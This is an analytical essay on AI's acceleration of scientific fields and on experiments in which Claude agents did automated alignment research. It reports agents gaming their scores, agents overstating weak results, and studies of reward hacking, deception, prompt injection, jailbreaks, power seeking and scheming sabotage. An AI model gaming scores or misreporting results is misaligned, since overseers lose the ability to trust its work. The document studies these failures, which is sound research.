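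The October release put many subjects in the position of foliations at once. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields Medalist, said that OpenAI had "annihilated my field of research". Wilton described open problems as a resource that mathematicians had built up over decades or centuries, and that gives them long-term goals and a way to measure progress. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports that Ken Ono, a mathematician who left academia for an AI company, told students at Berkeley that their profession might not exist when they graduated. If such warnings drive good students away, human understanding of mathematics could grow more slowly even as the number of theorems rises rapidly.

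Bessis's standard is about people, though, and a theorem can be useful before many people understand it. The 7/8 theorem removed the need for unproved assumptions about the zeta function from many existing results, and other researchers were soon building on it. Roman Sauer was stunned to find a favourite trick of his, replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics, in OpenAI's solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems. So at least one mathematician learned more about where an idea he already had could be applied.

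Practical usefulness would be an even worse measure. One new result in theoretical computer science is a faster method for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The usual method takes about n log n steps for n data points, and the new one lowers the power of the logarithm from 1 to just under 1. For a billion data points, the formula predicts a saving of less than one step in a trillion. Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to use the method soon, but says that people who harp on this don't understand what mathematical progress looks like.

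The ratio of 68 therefore probably overstates the progress of mathematics by a lot, but even a tenth of it would be far more than the evidence suggests for any laboratory science.

### AI research

AI researchers can measure part of their progress with a single number. For a text made up of N tokens (words or pieces of words), a model's log-perplexity is

−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A model with a perplexity of 4 is about as unsure of the next token as someone choosing among four equally likely options. In November 2026 OpenAI published this number for 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code.

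Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that the sudden jump in the data reflects work human researchers had done over a long period. OpenAI had struggled to train larger models for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The jump therefore doesn't show that AI has made AI research seven times faster.

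The number also covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indexes don't show the jump seen in perplexity. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

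METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. This is closer to a measure of AI's speed-up, but it compares current progress with past progress rather than with progress in the same year without AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, as METR guessed, and the contributions add up, then a rate that used to be 1 would now be 1.2 without AI and 2 with it, a speed-up of about 1.7.

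That may be too high. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models also started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company began using reinforcement learning to train them to reason at length. Coding agents weren't good enough then to explain the change. Anthropic's models had no such jump until late 2025, so the same training method may have produced the same speedup there a year later. But Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's findings to mean that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which is a doubling plausibly due to AI.

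Outsiders can't easily tell how uneven the acceleration has been. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR adds that its researchers and Anthropic's were both quite unsure how to interpret what they saw.

### Biology and medicine

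The evidence in biology consists mostly of single cases, because biologists have no equivalent of a list of 100 famous problems with the date each was solved. In each case, AI sped up the search for an idea or a molecule, but it is hard to tell how much sooner the field learned anything as a result.

Co-Scientist matched an unpublished result from José Penadés's team, which explained how certain pieces of DNA that behave like viruses get into so many species of bacteria. They attach themselves to tails made by different viruses, and the tail determines which bacteria they can enter. Penadés later told *New Scientist* that everything had already been published in separate bits and that the system had put them together. That ability is useful, but it saved no time here because the team had already finished its experiments. Nobody knows whether the team would have pursued the right idea if it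 had seen Co-Scientist's five ideas at the start.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted to edit genes. Together the agents worked for about 20,000 hours, roughly what ten people work in a year. In October CNN reported (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*) that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, considered it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told *The New York Times* that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its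 biology team could not see them.

The dispute is mostly about credit, but it also matters for how large the speed-up was. If a group in Copenhagen already had the result and was about to publish it, biologists learned of the system only slightly earlier than they would have anyway. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do. With CRISPR itself, many years passed between the first observation of the repeated sequences and the experiments that explained them.

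Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, has gone much further. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule, and says this took about 18 months. In a trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval, received the drug on 9 September 2026. According to the company's announcement, the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

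Human trials of rentosertib began in late 2021, so they will have lasted eight or nine years by then. If the design stage would have taken four years without AI, the whole route would have taken about 13 years instead of 11, a speed-up of about 1.2 times. One drug cannot show whether AI also raises the share of candidates that succeed, which could matter more than the time saved. Most drugs that enter human trials fail, and it will be some years before companies have enough results from AI-designed drugs to compare success rates.

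### Physics, materials and social science

In theoretical physics, checking a result can be almost as quick as in mathematics. In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), Alfredo Guevara, Andrew Strominger and three colleagues, two of them with ties to OpenAI, studied collisions of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had long believed that one type of collision could not happen in the simplest approximation. The team found that it can when the particles' directions line up in a special way, and worked out the cases with up to six gluons by hand. GPT-5.2 simplified the very long expressions that resulted, spotted a pattern and guessed a formula for any number of gluons. Another OpenAI model proved the formula in about 12 hours. The physicists then tested it without a collider, using a standard rule that builds each case from smaller ones.

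Materials scientists usually have to make a material to test a prediction about it. Microsoft's program MatterGen proposes crystals with properties that the user requests. In one test, its developers requested materials with a resistance to compression of 200 gigapascals, and a laboratory made one of the proposals, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. Its measured resistance was 169 gigapascals, close to the target. Mikkel Juelsholt, a chemist, then pointed out that the material seemed to be a disordered compound that chemists had described in 1972 and that was in MatterGen's training data.

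There is still no reliable direct measurement of how much AI has sped up materials science. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that an AI tool had increased the number of new materials found in a large company's laboratory by 44%. Prominent economists praised the paper, but in May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings.

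In social science, AI can sometimes predict what an experiment will show. Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments in which more than 100,000 Americans had read different messages and answered questions. They asked GPT-4 how people of various backgrounds would respond, and used its answers to predict each message's effect. The predicted and real effects had a correlation of 0.85, so the predictions accounted for about 72% (0.85²) of the variation between effects. The predictions were at least as accurate for studies that were unpublished when GPT-4 was trained.

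A researcher could use such predictions to choose the best five of a hundred messages before paying for a survey. But these surveys were already among the quickest experiments in social science. A person's answers after reading a paragraph are also very different from a town's response to a change in its schools or taxes, which economists still have to wait years to see.

### What scientists report

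*AI in Science*, by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, is the only large comparison that covers many fields. Codreanu and colleagues used millions of chatbot conversations, an inventory of specialised models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

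Scientists also spend some of the time AI saves them checking its output. Codreanu told Hall that among scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Someone who works 45 hours a week, saves seven and spends a quarter of that on checking gains about five hours. If they put all of the gained time into more of the same work, their output would rise by 13%.

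*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu, reports that almost a third of respondents in the physical sciences and engineering named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, compared with nearly a quarter of all respondents. Researchers in health and the life sciences spent the largest share of their saved time on checking, which for them can mean running an experiment.

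These numbers fit the feedback view's prediction, but they are less reliable than they look. The survey recruited scientists through online panels, where frequent users of AI may be overrepresented, and 15 of the 18 authors work for or with Google, which sells AI tools. A growing backlog means that ideas are arriving faster than scientists test them, but the number of tests could be rising too. The study also doesn't examine whether the untested hypotheses are any good, although Codreanu suspects that many are worth considering. About half the respondents said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work.

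People are also poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have become much better since then, but there is no reason to think scientists have become better at estimating their own time savings.

Records of use avoid that problem, but they don't measure acceleration, because a field could use AI constantly and still wait just as long for its experiments. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions with Claude. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), scientists used Claude most for tasks it already does well rather than for the problems they consider hardest. Liao and colleagues similarly found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's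 research messages to ChatGPT.

### Why paper counts mislead

One way to compare acceleration across fields is to count the papers each field produces. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) counted papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post work before journals publish it. The number of papers grew fastest in the AI category, where mentions of language models also rose steeply. Brand suggests that the biggest effect of language models on open academic science so far may have been more research about language models.

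Papers had not become fuller, at least by the number of figures, tables and theorems in them. Output per author had risen, but mostly because papers had more authors. If four people who have each written one paper put all their names on all four, each has four papers instead of one, but science has gained nothing. Brand's data end in June 2026 and so miss the autumn's mathematics, which also shows why paper counts are a poor measure of scientific progress. OpenAI's October release had nearly two papers for every problem, and in a count of papers the proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds no more than a routine paper that nobody reads.

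### Which view fits the pattern

Mathematics has sped up most, AI research less, and the laboratory sciences least, as one would expect if the speed of research depends on how quickly researchers get feedback. The exceptions within each field also fit this explanation. The quick successes in physics and biology were a formula and a database search, and the delays came when someone had to test a drug or find out what an enzyme does.

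Feedback doesn't explain the timing, however. Mathematicians have had computer programs that check proofs for decades, and Lean dates from 2013, but the famous problems were solved in 2026, mainly because the models had become more capable. Their ability is also fairly broad, since one company's release covered most areas of mathematics and Sauer's trick appeared in two distant parts of the field. This gives some support to the view that research is one general skill, but only within mathematics and closely related theoretical subjects.

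The separate-crafts view is weakest at explaining the differences between fields. It treats theoretical physics as a different craft from pure mathematics, but a language model still made a real contribution to theoretical physics. The view better explains the errors of MatterGen and the A-Lab, which an experienced crystallographer might have caught.

The pace of optimizations, such as more efficient versions of known algorithms, fits none of the three views well. For *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), published in August, METR had AI agents collect records of discoveries in many areas and looked for a change of pace around January 2026. According to the findings quoted by Human Progress, the discovery of software security flaws had accelerated sharply and that of mathematical results somewhat, but optimizations showed no dramatic change. Both the feedback view and the general-skill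 view implied a surge, since a computer can score an optimization in seconds and programming is what the models do best. Perhaps the known algorithms were already close to the best possible, or perhaps companies kept their improvements to themselves, an explanation METR considers quite plausible. The mathematics finding was out of date within two months, and the optimization finding may be out of date too.

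Differences in attention may also explain some of the pattern. Proving a famous theorem brings publicity, and OpenAI tried 4,000 mathematical problems, while nobody has made a comparable effort in ecology or linguistics. But attention can't be the main reason medicine lags, because investors have put billions of dollars into AI for drug discovery over the past decade. Patients in rentosertib trials still have to take the drug for months before anyone knows whether it works.

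## What automated alignment researchers have done so far

The clearest evidence on whether agents can do alignment research comes from two experiments that Anthropic published in 2026. In both, copies of its model Claude looked for better ways to train other AI models. Anthropic calls these agents automated alignment researchers. The agents chose their own methods, wrote the code, ran the training and read one another's results. People chose the problems and decided how to score the answers.

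### A weak teacher and a strong student

Wen, Qiu and colleagues described the first experiment in April, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. It concerned how well a model can perform after learning from flawed judgements. Companies train today's models partly on human judgements of their answers. If AI systems became much more capable than people, those judgements would contain more mistakes, because people wouldn't fully understand the work they were judging. Researchers can't yet test this on an AI that outdoes people at everything, so they use a small language model (the teacher) in place of the human and train a larger one (the student) on its judgements.

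Here the teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. The main task was to judge which of two replies to a chat user was better. The researchers had the correct labels but hid them from the agents. They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W),

where W is the teacher's accuracy, S is the accuracy of the student after training on the teacher's labels, and C is the accuracy the student would reach after training on the correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80% with correct labels. If the teacher's labels get it to 65%, the PGR is 5/20, or 0.25. A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that the teacher's mistakes did no harm.

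Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. In the example above, the student would be right 64.6% of the time at 0.23 and 79.4% at 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour for each agent.

The conditions of the comparison favoured the agents. The two researchers were tuning known methods to set a baseline, while the agents were free to invent new ones and had many more hours. The agents could also submit as many solutions as they liked and see the score each time, so the winning method may have scored well partly because it was fitted to that particular test. These advantages probably don't explain the whole difference, because the same method later did almost as well on a mathematics task.

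### One of the agents' methods

A method called Overlap Density scored 0.75. It tries to work out which of the teacher's labels are wrong, without seeing the correct ones, and discards them before training. It has four steps:

1. Run every example through the untrained student and record the student's internal representation of it, which is a long list of numbers. Examples that the student treats as similar have similar lists.
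2. Score each of the teacher's labels. A label scores higher if similar examples have the same label, and if a simple statistical model can predict it from the list. Examples that resemble many others also get a higher score, as do examples on which the teacher was fairly sure but not certain.
3. Keep the half with the highest scores, while balancing the two possible labels.
4. Train the student on that half only.

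For example, suppose the student represents ten pairs of replies almost identically, and the teacher labeled the first reply as better in nine of them. The tenth label is probably a mistake, so the method gives it a low score, in effect using the student's existing knowledge to correct the teacher.

Wen and colleagues call this idea "alien", meaning people might not have thought of it, though it is easy enough to follow once explained. They spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. That may change, since they expect agents rewarded only for results to eventually produce methods that are hard to verify.

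### Other tasks and a production model

The researchers then tested the two best methods on tasks the agents had not designed them for, judging whether solutions to math problems and code were correct. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 in math and 0.47 in coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 in math but made results worse in coding. It relied heavily on guesses the student made before training, which were much less accurate for code.

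A third test applied one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, but here it improved the result by only half a point, well within the noise. It uses the untrained model's own preferences to correct the labels, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to help. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured the preferences too crudely. Anthropic describes this method as the agents' most effective, but a different method scored 0.97, and this test provides little evidence of how that one would perform.

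Transfer matters a great deal here because calculating a PGR requires the correct labels, which a company would not have if its AI were better than any human at the task. The company would have to choose a method that had worked on problems with known answers and hope that it also worked on the real one. The coding and production results give some reason to worry that it would not.

### Ten alignment failures

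The second experiment targeted faults that companies already try to remove from their models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents one fault at a time. Four other agents first surveyed the literature. Each of the five then proposed a method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. It then used the method to train a small model (2 to 7 billion parameters) for about half an hour on one processor, shared the score with the others, and started again. Each team had up to 48 hours. The agents were not allowed to train the small model on a stronger model's answers.

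Each fault had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the researchers calculated the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method had closed:

c = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed three quarters of its gap. The overall score for k benchmarks is the geometric mean,

(c₁ × c₂ × ... × cₖ)^(1/k).

If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63%, but the geometric mean is only 43%. If it closes none of the gap on just one benchmark, its overall score is zero. This makes it hard to score well by fixing the fault in only one kind of test.

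The table shows the best results from the first version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

| Fault | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Aims for a good score instead of what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it otherwise treats as false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output | 79% |
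| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's gender or race affect what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
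| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth to agree with the user | 26% |

### Hidden tests, audits and larger models

To find out whether the models had really changed, Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark for each fault from the agents. Each hidden benchmark measured the fault in a different setting. The one for prompt injection, for example, involved an AI that uses tools. For every fault, the model trained with the top method did better on the hidden benchmark than the untrained model.

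Having several benchmarks seems to have been essential. When a team worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on another. On a third, the training widened the gap by 12%.

The researchers also audited the models with Petri, an open-source tool. One AI model invents a new scenario and tries to provoke the fault in a conversation of one, three or five turns. An AI judge then grades the worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The trained models did better than the originals on almost every fault and conversation length.

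Improvements in the audit didn't always match those on the benchmarks. For prompt injection, the winning method lowered the audit score from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86% of the way to a perfect 1 and close to the 79% on the benchmarks. For deception, it lowered the score only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the way, compared with 82% on the benchmarks. A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did just as well in the audit, so the agents' later improvements on the benchmarks may have done little to make the model more honest in new situations.

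The methods continued to work on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had used. In two further week-long runs, twelve agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once, as measured by audits, in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. The average audit score fell from 6.2 to 4.9 in the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 in the larger one.

In these runs, the researchers also measured how often the models refused harmless requests. The versions with the highest safety scores did so more often than the original model, so the researchers rejected them. On the smaller model, the best rejected version had a safety score of 48 and the best acceptable one had 22, so without this check the agents would have appeared to do more than twice as well by making the model less useful.

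In the main experiment, a similar check covered general knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions, but it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell under all ten winning methods, though each drop was within the margin of error. If training had no effect and the ten results were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. The results aren't fully independent, because some of the methods share a starting model, but the pattern still suggests a real decline. The first version of the paper stated that the methods preserved general capability, while the revised version states that they "largely" did. The revision also dropped "Reliably" from the title.

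Agents in both experiments sometimes gamed the score. The researchers excluded the cases they found, which made up 2.4% of the methods in the second experiment.

### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

Agents that help align future AI systems may have to work on models more capable than themselves. Chen and colleagues made a first attempt at this by having Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. It tried more than 50 sets of data in about 60 hours. Training on the best set, which had only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual alignment procedure.

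That figure calls for some caution, because the usual procedure has to deal with much more than ten faults. The Petri audits, an independent check in the main experiment, were also the target this time. Sonnet 5 scored 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, only slightly below the 158 of the model it trained. Nobody knows yet whether the improvement would survive if the model later went through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, as production models usually do.

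### Agents against 28 researchers

For comparison, the company recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the faults. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults, and could spend up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the people 20%. But the agents' figure averages the best method from each of several runs, while the people's figure averages all their ideas. Comparing the best agent method with the best human idea gives a much smaller difference, 82% against 68%. Those two approaches were also similar. Both recorded the model's answer to a plain question and trained it to give the same answer when the question comes with pressure to lie.

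Chen and colleagues acknowledge two larger problems with the comparison. One is that the human researchers wrote a plan and never saw its results, so they could not revise it, while the agents could learn from a bad result and try again. The geometric mean makes this a severe handicap, because a plan that helps on three benchmarks and slightly hurts on a fourth scores zero, even if its author could have fixed the problem in an afternoon. All nine human ideas for reward hacking and social bias scored zero.

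The other problem is that the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy trials. If 150 methods all really closed 50% of the gap, and chance typically moved each measurement by 5 points, the best would appear to close about 63%. The hidden tests and audits make it unlikely that the agents' gains were mostly luck, but their lead over the human researchers is probably smaller than it looks.

The agents would still be useful if they had only matched the people, because they cost much less. The people earned $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 for an idea. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so a team of five could work for 6.4 hours for about $130, plus the cost of the processors. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find.

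### Do agents need a direction?

The results of the two experiments seem to conflict on whether it helps to tell agents where to start. In the first, each of the nine agents on one team had a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. A second team without starting points soon settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, though it still reached almost three times the human score. In the second experiment, 30 teams that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than 30 that chose their own direction.

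Much of the conflict arises because the two experiments tested different things. The first varied the directions within a team. In each of the second's 30 guided teams, all five agents started from the same human idea, so the result shows that these ideas were no better as starting points than the agents' own, but not whether variety helps. The human ideas were also detailed plans. While developing the first experiment, Wen and colleagues had found that detailed ideas written in advance by Claude led to much worse results than vague directions. Many of the detailed ideas sounded sensible but didn't work, and the agents wasted time finding that out.

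Chen and colleagues did test variety for one fault, jailbreaks. Seven teams gave each agent a different human idea, seven shared one idea, and seven had none. The researchers sorted the methods into eight families and measured their variety by the Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of recent methods that belong to family i. An entropy of H bits means as much variety as 2^H families in equal use. The teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits, or about 3.7 families, and those with one shared idea at 1.5 bits, or 2.8 families. The difference disappeared after about 20 methods, and all the teams ended near 0.4 bits, or 1.3 families. Their scores were too close to separate, although the teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead.

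The variety of methods faded quickly in the second experiment but lasted in the first, even though the agents could read one another's results in both. Perhaps the agents in the second experiment converged because one family of methods works best against jailbreaks. They were also more capable than the earlier agents and had a shared survey of the literature, so they may have needed less help to find a good starting point. Chance may also have contributed, because the first experiment had only one team of each kind.

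Even the unguided teams in the second experiment still relied on human ideas, because they read literature that people had written and worked towards benchmarks that people had chosen. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a later study of how people direct research agents, found that people still play a pivotal role in creating new benchmarks, especially in coming up with the ideas.

### Research without a score

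Other groups are building benchmarks for more kinds of alignment research. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) covers interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. An agent must search more than 131,000 features, or patterns of activity, in a Google model to find one that corresponds to a given concept. The score depends on how strongly and selectively the feature responds to the concept, and on whether changing the feature changes what the model writes. The benchmark has 20 such tasks, with reference answers from experts.

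Agents do much worse when they have to decide for themselves what would count as success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI to Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the agents in the second Anthropic experiment. It had six days and $3,000 of model use for each, plus computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

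The two agents completed all the engineering without help, but they tested their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. They had no score to show them how much work remained, so they had to judge for themselves when a question was settled.

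Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had done the work and may have preferred their own approach. The questions differed from Anthropic's in many ways besides lacking a score, so the contrast suggests but does not establish that agents do best where feedback is quick and clear.

Anthropic's experiments show that agents can already make progress on alignment problems that have a trustworthy score. Both experiments included only such problems, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that many of the most important alignment tasks have no trustworthy score.

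## Would alignment research keep pace with capabilities research?

Only some problems in alignment research have a trustworthy score. Some alignment researchers look inside models to learn how they work. Others prove theorems about idealized agents, devise ways for people to supervise systems that know more than they do, or build safeguards that should hold even if a model acts against its users. These subfields have little in common except their purpose, so agents will probably speed them up by different amounts.

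Alignment research may not need the same speed-up as capabilities research to keep pace. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* compares the most capable AI a company has built with the most capable AI it knows how to make safe. Problems start when the first becomes more capable than the second. A small speed-up in alignment research may be enough to prevent this if the remaining safety problems are easy, but even a speed-up equal to that of capabilities research may be too little if they are very hard.

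### How people judge alignment research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Research is easiest to judge when its goal is to raise a number, such as a model's score on an honesty test. Both Anthropic experiments had this kind of goal, as does much capabilities research.

Ordinary experimental science is harder to judge. For example, researchers might train a small model to deceive its users, form a theory about why the deception survives further training, and test the theory's predictions. They can't measure the theory's quality with a single score, but a bad theory will usually lead to a wrong prediction sooner or later. Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is like this, and that it has advantages over biology. Unlike a neuroscientist studying a brain, an AI researcher can read or change every number in a model and repeat an experiment as often as the budget allows.

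Conceptual work is the hardest to judge, because nobody can settle it with an experiment or a proof before having to rely on it. Examples include a list of the ways an AI might escape control, or an argument that a company's whole safety plan is sound. Carlsmith calls work conceptual based on what evidence is available to test it, not on how deep the thinking is. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count as conceptual work in this sense, because astronomers could test it.

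Carlsmith hopes that agents will automate experimental work first and that the experiments will then make conceptual work easier to judge. For instance, researchers could plant errors in philosophical arguments and measure which methods of supervision help people find them. This would be useful, but although a person can check an error that an AI reviewer points out, they have nothing to examine when the reviewer reports that nothing is missing. That is a serious problem for a list of dangers, where one missing item could matter more than all the others.

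In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) describes another difficult step, turning a vague worry into a precise question. For example, many people worry that an AI might pretend to share its developers' goals, but to test for this, researchers must define it precisely enough to be confident that the test measures the right thing. In March 2026 Africa expected AI to automate nearly all well-specified technical work in alignment within a year, but to make this step only about twice as fast within 18 months. Africa admits that there is hardly any quantitative evidence about how well AI can do this step.

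### A model of ten research areas

Jan Wehner (2026), in *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, tried to forecast the order in which areas of AI research would become ten times faster. He scored five safety areas and five capabilities areas from 1 to 10 on seven factors. A higher score means that AI should be able to speed up the area sooner. An area's overall score is the weighted average

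(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + w₇x₇) / (w₁ + w₂ + ... + w₇),

where xᵢ is its score on factor i and wᵢ is the weight of that factor. The table works this out for the lowest-scoring area, alignment theory, and the highest-scoring one, agent scaffolding, which is the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. A scheming AI is one that secretly pursues a goal of its own.

| Factor | Weight | Alignment theory | Agent scaffolding |
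|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 2.12 | 7.50 |
| Engineering rather than insight | 1.5 | 1.50 | 7.50 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.00 | 5.88 |
| Quality of feedback | 2.5 | 1.38 | 7.50 |
| Limited by labour rather than computing power | 2.5 | 10.00 | 6.62 |
| Low risk of sabotage by a scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.00 | 9.00 |
| Companies' incentive to automate it | 0.5 | 1.88 | 8.75 |
| Weighted sum | 8.6 | 34.76 | 63.20 |
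| Overall score (sum divided by 8.6) | | 4.04 | 7.35 |

The safety areas average 5.21 and the capabilities areas 6.45. Wehner concludes that most capabilities research will probably speed up first, mainly because its feedback is better.

The computing power factor has a surprisingly large effect on the scores. Alignment theorists need hardly any computer chips, so their field scores 10 out of 10 on this factor, which supplies 25 of its 34.76 points. Without the factor, the weights add up to 6.1, so alignment theory scores 9.76/6.1, or 1.60, and agent scaffolding scores 46.65/6.1, or 7.65. The next table shows the scores for all ten areas without this factor.

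| Area | Kind | All seven factors | Without computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding | Capabilities | 7.35 | 7.65 |
| Efficiency of training and use | Capabilities | 7.09 | 7.84 |
| Producing training data | Capabilities | 6.22 | 7.18 |
| Later training (post-training) | Capabilities | 6.21 | 6.96 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety | 5.93 | 5.23 |
| Control of untrusted AI | Safety | 5.78 | 4.82 |
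| Interpretability | Safety | 5.53 | 4.57 |
| Initial training (pretraining) | Capabilities | 5.37 | 6.70 |
| Supervising more capable AI | Safety | 4.76 | 3.94 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 4.04 | 1.60 |
| Safety average | | 5.21 | 4.03 |
| Capabilities average | | 6.45 | 7.27 |

With the factor included, pretraining scores lower than three of the safety areas, because testing a new pretraining idea can take a lot of expensive computing. Removing the factor puts every capabilities area above every safety area and widens the gap between the averages from 1.2 points to 3.2.

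Wehner had good reason to include computing power, since a million extra researchers help less in a field where everyone is already waiting for chips. But in his average, a high score on one factor can offset a low score on another, and plentiful labour helps little if nobody can tell which of its results are right. A weighted geometric mean, in which low scores count for more, gives alignment theory 2.7 and agent scaffolding 7.3. However, someone who thinks a shortage of chips is the main limit on capabilities research could reasonably raise the weight on computing power from 2.5. At about 5.4, the two averages would be equal.

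The scores are therefore only a rough guide to the order, and they don't measure how large any speed-up would be. Wehner spent about a week on the model, combined his own ratings with those of three chatbots, and describes his conclusions as uncertain. However, the result doesn't depend on the scheming factor. Without it, the averages are 5.4 and 6.3.

### Cheap proofs and difficult definitions

Wehner published his model in January 2026, before AI systems began solving famous problems in mathematics. As late as March, Africa expected AI to automate well-specified mathematical work 6 to 12 months later than experiments on AI models. By autumn, mathematics had sped up more than any other field. Wehner ranked alignment theory last, but that ranking may be out of date because alignment theory uses a lot of mathematics.

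If proof checkers raised alignment theory's feedback score from 1.38 to 7.5, the same as agent scaffolding's, and better models raised its insight score from 1.5 to 6, its overall score would rise to 6.61, third out of ten. But this calculation treats alignment theory as if it consisted entirely of proofs.

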